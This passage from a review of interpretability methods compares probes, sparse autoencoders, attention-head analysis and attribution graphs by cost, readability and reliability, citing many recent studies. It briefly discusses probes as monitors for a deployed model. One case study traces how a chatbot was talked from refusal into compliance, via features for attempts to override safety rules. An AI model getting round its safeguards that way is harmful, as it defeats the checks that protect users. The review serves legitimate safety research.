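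Storage is a problem because activations are much larger than the text that produces them. The word "Dallas" takes up six bytes, but one of Llama's activations takes up 8,192 bytes, at two bytes per number. The 4 billion activations in the example would fill 33 terabytes for one layer and about a petabyte for all 32. Researchers can produce activations during training instead of storing them, but then they have to rerun the language model for every new SAE.

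Collecting activations from the largest models requires its own engineering work. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company modified software for serving language models and collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. At that rate, collecting as many activations as the GPT-4 SAE used would take about two weeks.

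Even very large dictionaries leave much out. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and they expected that finding all the features in all layers would take much more compute than training the model did.

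### Running a probe or an SAE on every token

A developer who wants to monitor a model in use has to pay the running cost on every token. A language model needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 billion operations. A probe multiplies 4,096 pairs of numbers and adds the products, which takes about 8,000. The encoder of an SAE does the same for each of its 131,072 features:

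2 × 4,096 × 131,072 ≈ 1.07 billion operations

| Computation | Operations per token | Relative to the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | 16 billion | 100% |
| One probe | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| 1,000 probes at one layer | 8.2 million | 0.05% |
| SAE encoder at one layer | 1.07 billion | 7% |
| SAE encoders at all 32 layers | 34 billion | 215% |

An SAE at one layer is practical for many purposes, but SAEs at every layer would triple the computation needed to run the model. Storing 32 such SAEs would also take a lot of memory, because they have 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as the language model. If the software skips inactive features, the decoder adds little computation, only about 0.8 million operations with 100 active features.

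A developer who needs only a few features can avoid most of this computation. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each feature's strength depends only on its own encoder direction, bias and threshold, so computing 16 features takes about as much compute as running 16 probes. A TopK SAE doesn't allow this shortcut, because the encoder has to compute every value to find the k largest.

Probes take so little compute to run that a developer could apply thousands of them to every token, but they may not stay accurate in deployment.

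### Labels for each concept

The main cost of a probe is its labelled data. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 examples of 100 tokens each. An H100 can run the 8-billion-parameter model on all of them in about three seconds, and fitting the probe takes little computing. But if a person spends one minute on each label, labelling takes about 17 hours. At $30 an hour, that costs $500, more than three times the estimate for training an SAE on one layer.

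Researchers can reduce this labeling work by having a language model write or label the examples. Contrastive pairs also help, since one template can produce many examples. But someone still has to check that the examples represent the intended concept, and repeat this for each new concept. Training 131,072 probes with 200 examples each, to match the number of features in the SAE, would take about 26 million labels.

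For Templeton and colleagues, a main advantage of SAEs was that after training the dictionary once, they typically needed only one or a few well-chosen prompts to find the relevant features. For several concepts, they also used the same few examples to build a difference-of-means direction without the SAE. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that scored highest along them. In most cases, steering along the direction also failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where steering with the SAE feature worked.

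These few case studies used very little data, so their results do not apply to probes trained on hundreds of examples. Templeton and colleagues left open whether the advantage would matter in practice. The advantage is most plausible when a researcher wants to examine many concepts and has only a few examples of each. For one important concept, such as harmful requests, collecting good labels is often affordable.

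### Heads multiplied by prompts

Attention heads need no training, and the model computes their attention weights anyway. The cost comes from testing what the heads do. To ablate or patch each head separately, a researcher has to run the model once for every head and prompt:

number of runs = number of heads × number of prompts

Testing each head separately on 100 prompts takes 14,400 runs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 102,400 for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads and would need 921,600 runs, each using far more compute than a run of GPT-2. Tracing how heads affect one another takes even more compute, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of heads. GPT-2 small has about 9,500 pairs of heads in different layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 508,000.

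Attribution patching avoids this growth because 100 pairs of prompts take 200 ordinary runs and 100 backward passes, whatever the number of heads. Researchers still need to check its estimates by patching the most promising heads directly, but this is much less work than patching them all.

The number of prompts also determines how far anyone can trust the description of an attention head. Luger and colleagues discovered the limits of the head that handles years in Claude 3.5 Haiku only when they tested each year in turn. Running 1,000 short prompts takes little compute. Thinking of the right ones takes more effort, especially for a head with several unrelated functions.

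Using pairs of features to explain why a head attends to a token adds further work because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, the number of pairs grows quadratically. If 100 features are active at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for a single head. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that some behaviours are spread across several heads, so studying one head at a time could be misleading.

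### Hours per circuit

Circuits built from heads or neurons require no set-up, but the usual kind of attribution graph needs transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, trained on 1 billion tokens, would take about 210 hours on an H100. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,844 hours. At $3 an hour, the two training runs would cost about $630 and $11,500. The group's largest training run for Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 16 billion tokens.

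Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of computing to train because every feature has a separate output direction for each later layer. If the number of features per layer stays the same, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of weights. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computing by skipping inactive features and by starting from SAEs and transcoders already trained on single layers. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They released single-layer transcoders for all five sizes, so other researchers can trace circuits in these models without repeating the training.

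Computing a graph takes little time for short prompts. It needs about one backward pass per active feature, and Ameisen and colleagues report around 100 active features per token. A 20-token prompt would then need 2,000 backward passes, which would take about a second on an H100 for the 8-billion-parameter model. A 2,000-token prompt would have 100 times as many active features, and each pass would take about 100 times as long, so the graph would take more than three hours. For long prompts, the team can limit the calculation to the features with the most influence on the output.

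People then have to interpret the graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in less than ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Validation can take longer. Only about a quarter of the team's graphs were successful, so if unsuccessful graphs take as long to study, each useful graph takes four to eight hours before validation. The true figure may be lower because researchers can give up early on a graph that makes no sense.

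Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless consider this much faster than starting a research project from scratch. Without a graph, a researcher has to guess the mechanism and design an experiment for each guess, so the total time depends on how many guesses are needed and how long each takes to test. For a simple mechanism with an obvious hypothesis, a probe or a patching experiment may still be quicker.

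Larger transcoders can make human analysis harder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became more specific as the transcoders grew, so researchers have more features to group by hand, and a graph for one prompt may not contain the features that serve the same function in another.

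Work from 2026 could reduce both training and human labour. The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues do not require training a transcoder, and Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe individual neurons. If agents could also reliably group the parts of a circuit and run the follow-up interventions, computing would replace much of the human time.

### Coverage and inspection

SAEs produce far more features than people can practically label. Labeling 1.5 million features at five minutes each would take 125,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time work for one person. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in July 2024 that language models could label and score 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

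Most of the saving came from a simpler way to score the labels. In the older method, a language model predicts how active a feature is at every token. This took about 24,000 tokens of input and 1,600 of output for five passages. EleutherAI instead asked the model which passages activate the feature, or whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate it. This took about 780 tokens of input and 12 of output. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring a million features cost $2,540 instead of $96,000. The average of the two cheaper scores correlated at 0.61 with the older score, so they are only a rough substitute for it. Paying for either method doesn't guarantee that a label is accurate.

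At the same prices, labelling all 37 million features in *Qwen-Scope* would cost about $32,000 with Llama or $210,000 with Claude. A large laboratory can afford this, but reading the labels is harder. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live features, and at ten seconds per label, a person would need 33,000 hours to read them all.

Researchers avoid this by looking only at features that are active on the text they are studying. But with up to 300 active features per token, a 500-token answer could still involve 150,000 feature activations at a single layer. Many would be repeats, and software can rank the rest, but the researcher then relies on that ranking to find the ones that matter.

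Checking labels also gets harder as dictionaries grow, because their features become more specific. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but a test can miss the error if it only checks whether the label fits texts that activate the feature. Finding such errors requires texts that fit the label but do not activate the feature, and the team found this extremely expensive to test with GPT-4.

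The main constraint therefore differs by method. Probes need labels, which someone has to produce for each new concept. Attention-head and circuit analysis are limited mostly by the time of skilled people, although training transcoders for large models also takes a lot of computing. SAEs are limited by computing and storage when the aim is to cover every layer of a very large model, and by the work of inspecting features once a dictionary exists.

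Larger SAEs cover more concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that training loss fell predictably as they used more computing, and that a larger dictionary gave them features for rarer concepts. But each new feature also needs a label, a check and a judgement about whether it matters. They warned that the number of features and circuits would be a challenge even if researchers solved every other problem with SAEs.

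## Readability: what a person learns from each result

Readability is how well a person, or a language model substituting for one, can say what a result means and predict the method's next output. Someone who reads the label "cities in Texas" on an SAE feature should be able to predict that the feature will be active on "Houston" but not "Oakland". If those predictions are wrong, the reader hasn't understood the feature, even if the label seemed clear.

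A result's readability is separate from its accuracy. The label "cities in Texas" is easy to understand even if the feature is also active on country music or inactive on "Dallas", which would make the label wrong. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B is an exact record of what the model computed, but a person learns nothing from looking at its 4,096 numbers.

### What each method leaves to the reader

A probe returns one number for each text. The number is easy to read because the researcher chose its meaning in advance, but the researcher can't tell from it why the text got that score. If a Texas probe gives a high score to a recipe for chilli, the researcher has to go back to the text and the training examples to find out whether the probe detects Texas or only things that often appear alongside it.

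For each token, an SAE returns a list of features, each with a strength and usually a label. The reader has to decide which entries matter, whether their labels are accurate and what the entries mean together. A list that contains both "Texas" and "state capitals" does not show whether the model has combined the two.

An attention map is a grid of weights, one for each pair of tokens that a head can connect. A ten-token prompt gives 55 weights per head, or 56,320 for all the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Each weight points to a token, and a token can matter for many reasons. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, illustrate this with the argument that Socrates is mortal because he is human and all humans are mortal. If a method singles out the token "Socrates", the model may be responding to the word itself, its being a name, its role in the logic or its capital letter. The reader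 of an attention map has to find out which of these the head responded to and what it copied.

An attribution graph comes closest to an explanation but takes the most work to read. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) presents one for a 14-turn conversation in which a chatbot first refused a request, then complied and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. An algorithm reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, still far too many to read. The researchers then started from the nonsense, followed the strongest edges backwards by hand and grouped similar features. Their final diagram is easy to follow partly because they chose what to include.

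### How researchers score labels

SAE lists and attribution graphs are only as readable as the labels on their features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a way to produce and score labels automatically, first for neurons. One language model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a label. Another model receives the label and tries to predict the neuron's activations on other text. SAE researchers now commonly use three versions of this test:

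- In *simulation*, the model predicts how active the feature is on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.
- In *detection*, the model decides which passages activate the feature.
- In *fuzzing*, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier, which can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", much like the one that Gao and colleagues describe. The broad label "the word stop" has perfect recall because it covers every case where the feature is active, but it has low precision because it also covers "bus stop". The narrow label "stop after don't" has perfect precision but misses every "won't stop".

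The table shows how these labels would score if the model applied them perfectly. The simulation test uses the texts "Don't stop now" and "They won't stop at the bus stop", with one token per word and activations of 0 or 1. The detection tests use 20 passages that activate the feature, half with "don't stop" and half with "won't stop", and 20 that don't. Their score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of active passages the model classifies correctly and the share of inactive ones.

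| Label | Simulation | Detection, inactive passages without "stop" | Detection, inactive passages with "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The word "stop" (too broad) | 0.76 | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 0.67 | 75% | 75% |

The choice of inactive passages determines whether the broad label or the narrow one scores higher on detection. Passages drawn at random rarely contain "stop", so the broad label would probably get a perfect score on an ordinary detection test. EleutherAI proposes drawing harder examples from passages that activate similar features.

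None of these tests suits a feature that is defined by its effects. EleutherAI describes one that is active on a mix of function words and punctuation marks but makes the model more likely to produce "she" and "her". The label "promotes female pronouns" is informative but does not help predict which tokens activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a test that changes a feature's strength and scores how well the label explains the effect. This test accounted for some features that the others missed.

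### What a high score is worth

A label can get a high score for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software that prepared the tests put an average of 1.9 marks on each active passage and 3.6 on each inactive one. Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks without reading the label or the passage. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read both.

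The rule requires the number of marks in the inactive passages. A version without that number still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. A good fuzzing score on these data is therefore weak evidence that a label is accurate. But Chen did not show that the flaw changes which features rank highest, and also found that labels carry information. In a simulation test on ordinary text without such clues, predictions from the real labels had an average correlation of 0.33 with the activations, compared with 0.01 for shuffled labels.

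Scores for the same feature also vary with details of the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation on a small model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable test overall, and fuzzing was the least reliable.

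Average scores changed much less than the scores of individual features. Under simulation and detection, the ten best features in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who uses these scores to choose features for a circuit or a steering experiment may therefore be choosing largely by luck.

A low score doesn't show whether the problem is the feature or its label. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *DECODE* that language models both write and grade the labels, with little human checking. Their system collects labels from three models and scores each label with three tests. A person then sorts a selection of features into categories, which separate labels that miss a pattern in the wording or context from features that have no coherent pattern. A classifier trained on these judgements sorts the remaining features, so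 three experts were able to cover a dictionary of 16,384 features.

Direct tests with people are rarer. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read a feature's label and a passage, then predicted whether the feature would be active. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, with no false positives. This is good evidence that experts can use such labels, but the features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is weak evidence about typical features.

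Better labels may also help. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free-text labels with descriptions in a structured language. These were as accurate as ordinary labels but shorter and more consistent, and in user studies they helped people understand what features do. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent proposed competing labels and tested them on targeted prompts. The resulting labels were better than those written in one attempt.

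### Splitting and absorption

A feature's label can fit every passage that activates the feature and still mislead, because the feature may be inactive on other passages that fit the label equally well. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested for this without using labels. A language model was given 15 passages that activated a feature and wrote ten similar ones, and the test measured how many of the new passages also activated the feature.

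Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges checked 62 of the passages that failed to activate a feature and rated 79% of them as indistinguishable from the originals. The rate was similar, 83%, for passages that did activate the feature, so poor writing does not explain the failures. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew.

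Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *A is for Absorption* how such gaps can arise. They studied whether SAE features track the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the concept "starts with L" had split into two features, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. This feature splitting does little harm if the reader finds both features, and two specific features may even be more useful than one general one.

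Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it also encoded the information that the word begins with S.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction p and "short" has the direction c, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation at "short" is then p + c, because the word has both properties. The SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

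| | Features active on "short" | Total strength | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | p at strength 1, c at strength 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Absorption | (p + c)/√2 at strength 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

Absorption gives the same reconstruction with fewer active features and a smaller L1 penalty. The encoder can easily produce it. If the "starts with S" feature has the encoder direction p − c, its value is 0 on "short" and 1 on other words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in small SAEs trained on artificial concepts. The SAE recovered every concept perfectly when the concepts occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another.

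To check that the same thing happens in Gemma, the researchers ablated features at the token "short". Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the part of that feature that pointed along a probe's "starts with S" direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect, so the feature did carry the information about the letter.

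The team found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over. The examples shown to a reader come from passages on which the feature is active, so the label "starts with S" looks right on all of them and the reader doesn't see the cases the feature misses. A feature labelled "deception" could have similar gaps.

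Some splits follow no concept. Kim and colleagues give the hypothetical example of two features that divide mathematical terms between them arbitrarily. Each feature looks sensible alone, so testing them one at a time can't reveal the problem. Zhang and Wang found a related pattern they call sharding in an SAE for a small model. One feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", and the two were rarely active together. Yet their decoder directions were similar, and adding either one raised the logit of the same test word by about 0.6. Labels based on when the features are active wouldn't show this shared effect.

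### Does each feature represent one concept?

Two studies from 2026 tested more broadly whether features represent single concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, a paper at the EACL conference in March, measured how differently a unit behaves on texts from different categories. For a unit and k categories, the separability score is

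D = √(H(M) − average of H(f₁), …, H(f_k)) / √(log₂ k)

Here fᵢ is the distribution of the unit's activations on category i, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. A unit with the same distribution of activations on every category scores 0, and one whose activations never overlap between categories scores 1. A unit that is either on or off, and is on for all texts about sport but only half of those about business, scores 0.56.

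The researchers compared the entries of Gemma-2-2B's hidden-state vector with the features of two SAEs that had about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The average scores were:

| Categories | Original model | Smaller SAE | Larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopaedia topics | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
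| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs were better in every case, but many features were still active for several categories. Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of these units were common to all four in the original model, compared with about 18% in the smaller SAE.

The baseline is easy to beat, because single entries of the residual stream would be expected to mix concepts. The result does not show that SAE features are purer than MLP neurons. The score also gives a full 1 to any unit that is active on only one category, which may favour features that are rarely active. It also needs labelled categories, which *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) names as the main limitation of such measures. If the labels are as broad as sport and business, a feature could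 separate them perfectly while mixing tennis with chess.

Zhang and Wang's October study uses labels written by a language model instead of fixed categories. They argue that a dictionary should provide "atomic interpretable units", basic parts from which people can build explanations. They derive five requirements from this: each feature represents one concept, no two features represent the same concept, the dictionary covers all the concepts, no feature is dead, and few features are active at once.

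To test the first requirement, they gave a language model a feature's label and three passages on which the feature had low, medium and high activation. The model had to rank the passages by activation, and a random guess would be right one time in six. This design avoids a problem with rare features. If a feature responds only to Socrates and to Los Angeles, a random sample of text may mention neither. A label that mentions only Socrates would then get a perfect score, because the model could predict that the feature is inactive on every passage and be right.

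The researchers tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs and compared them by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation. The model ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The most dominant quarter did worse in 65% of the SAEs. The gap was larger for BatchTopK SAEs, with 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap.

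The difference of 2.3 percentage points is small, and labels for both groups were far better than guessing. The difference matters mainly because dominant features make up much of what a reader sees in a list or graph. These features were also more redundant, with a median of 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. A score that weights every feature in the dictionary equally can therefore make an SAE look more readable than it is in use.

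### One list for a whole turn

Accurate labels don't help much if there are too many of them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. To reduce this number, its researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on these averages. With 128 active features, a 351-token reply then produces 128 feature activations instead of about 45,000.

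Averaging also changes what the features represent. Details that vary from word to word largely cancel out, while the reply's topic, tone or style remains because it affects many tokens. In one example, a chatbot answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active features of the turn-averaged SAE included one for incorrect answers to puzzles about excluded digits.

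Der and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, they compared the two on 2,000 turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large dataset of real chatbot conversations. To test coverage, they showed the judge a summary of the turn's topic, structure, tone and other general properties, and asked it to choose the list of features that described it more completely. The judge preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time, according to Anthropic's note. The full paper gives 79.7% for a comparison that ranked each ordinary feature by its highest activation in the turn.

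In the other test, the judge had to pick the right turn from ten candidates. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token features. Specific words make a text easy to recognise, and averaging removes them. The turn-averaged SAE is therefore better for finding out what kind of reply a model gave, and the ordinary SAE for finding out exactly what the reply contained.

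The coverage result depends on the judge. When the researchers supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control its format, Sonnet chose the turn-averaged features only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. A smaller model set up the same way chose them 84.4% of the time. The similarity between feature labels and summaries, which can be measured without a judge, was also modestly higher for the turn-averaged features, at 0.663 compared with 0.617.

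In the 14-turn conversation, the team used turn-averaged features to trace the final nonsense back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With per-token features, the same procedure led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which explained nothing. This example is encouraging, but the researchers built the graph by hand for a single conversation, so we can't tell from it how often the method works. In tests on 300 other conversations, edges between the less readable per-token features predicted the effects of interventions better than edges between turn-averaged features.

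## Reliability: what survives new data, new training runs and interventions

Researchers can use four tests to check whether a readable result is also correct. The tests apply differently to each method:

| Test | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Attention heads | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the original model | Does not apply, since a probe rebuilds nothing | Does the model still work with the reconstructed activations? | Attention weights are exact records | Does the circuit alone behave like the full model? |
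| Stability across training runs | Depends on the examples rather than the random seed | Does another seed produce the same features? | Heads need no extra training | Would a newly trained dictionary give the same circuit? |
| Causal effect | Does the model use what the probe detects? | Does changing a feature have the expected effect? | Does the output depend on the head? | Does changing a component have the expected effect? |
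| Validity on new data | Does the probe still detect the concept? | Do the features keep their meaning? | Does the head do the same job in other texts? | Does the circuit explain other prompts? |

### What reconstructions leave out

Researchers often measure an SAE's reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − μ‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and μ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1. FVU counts errors in every direction equally, although the language model may depend heavily on some directions and ignore others. Researchers therefore also insert the reconstructions into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text:

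loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_normal)

L_normal is the model's usual loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations at one layer, and L_zero is its loss when all the activations at that layer are set to zero. L_zero is usually very high, so almost any SAE looks good by comparison. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.24 and 12, the SAE recovers 97.6% of the loss.

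A more demanding measure converts the damage into training compute. Researchers estimate how loss falls with training compute, then find how much compute would produce an ordinary model with a loss of 2.24. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, from 2.24 to 2.0. In that case, with the SAE that recovers 97.6% of the loss, the model performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

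Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE caused a loss of this size. The last small improvements in loss take most of the compute, so this doesn't mean the SAE missed 90% of what GPT-4 represents. But the model may depend on the missing information for its most advanced abilities. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explores reducing the damage differently, by adjusting the language model after training the SAE, so the SAE then describes a slightly different model than the original.

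A low FVU can also hide a large error. In many models, a few dimensions have extremely large values at certain tokens. These massive activations can place up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, separated this direction from the rest of the activation:

FVU = w × (FVU along the main direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU of the rest)

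Here w is the main direction's share of the variance. If w is 0.999 and the SAE reconstructs that direction perfectly, it can miss a third of the remaining variance and still explain 99.97% of the total. The researchers found nearly this in their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, which explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

This affects some public SAEs much more than others. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the error outside the main direction was typically about twice the reported error. In *Qwen-Scope*, it was about 99 times the reported error when Delisle and Tan included every token, but almost equal to it once they excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme values. The Qwen team also excludes such activations from training, so the higher figure mostly reflects tokens that the SAEs were not meant to handle.

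### Training the same SAE twice

If SAEs discovered a model's own concepts, two SAEs trained on the same activations should contain mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each SAE.

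The features of an SAE have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that paired each feature with one in the other SAE to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7.

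Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B. When the researchers compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Someone who trained only one SAE could easily have missed this feature or mistaken it for a basic unit of the model.

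The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found over 90% overlap for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

More data also helps, but reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how much is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, however, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference with 5 million tokens, and 29% did with 50 million.

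In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature in one SAE had a close match in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. The average may be higher than in the earlier study because this team compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary.

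Removing the stable features did much more damage to the model than removing the unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for how rarely the unstable ones were active. Labels also mentioned fragments of words in 38.9% of cases for unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

The individual features changed between runs, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. For example, one SAE might represent a plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct any point in the plane from at most two active features, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other. The training objective does not favor either set.

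### When the most important features are the least stable

The finding that stable features matter more has an exception among the features that matter most. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much the language model's loss rose when they ablated each one. In five of the ten models they tested, only 5–11% of the 50 highest-ranked features reappeared with another seed, compared with 47–63% of all features. Importance and stability still had a weak positive correlation across the whole dictionary, so the problem was concentrated at the top of the ranking, where researchers often get the features they use to build circuits.

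Massive activations explain the exception. An SAE can reconstruct the main direction, (1, 0), with a single feature that points along it, or with two features that point along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 0.83, because their second components cancel. TopK training doesn't favor the single feature as long as the SAE has active features to spare. Many other combinations would work equally well, so each seed leads to a different combination.

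Ablating one feature in such a combination does great damage because the second component no longer cancels. The feature then looks important even though it has no useful meaning of its own.

An L1 penalty favours the single feature because it needs a total strength of 1 instead of 1.67. When the researchers added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of top features that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Their main remedy was to remove the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The overlap for the whole dictionary remained between 44% and 68%, so the remedy fixed the ranking but not the general dependence on the seed.

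Probes avoid this problem because logistic regression with a standard penalty has one best solution for a given set of examples, though different examples can still produce a different probe. Attention heads are part of the model, so studying them doesn't require training a dictionary that could come out differently the next time. Circuits made from learned features may change when the dictionary is retrained.

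### Are SAE features basic units?

Even a perfectly stable dictionary might not contain the right units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines canonical units as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The dictionaries' dependence on random seeds is evidence against uniqueness, and the paper tests the other two properties.

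One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add features from a larger SAE to it. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature contains information the smaller SAE missed. If it gets worse, the feature repeats something the smaller SAE already represents. In a comparison of two SAEs for GPT-2 with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the larger SAE's features had no close match in the smaller one, including one that responded to "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and each increase in size tested this way revealed new features.

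Larger dictionaries also contained features that combine simpler concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn one feature for each colour and shape, six in total, and activate two for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature solution because it activates fewer features.

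The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. For example, it broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included features for scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

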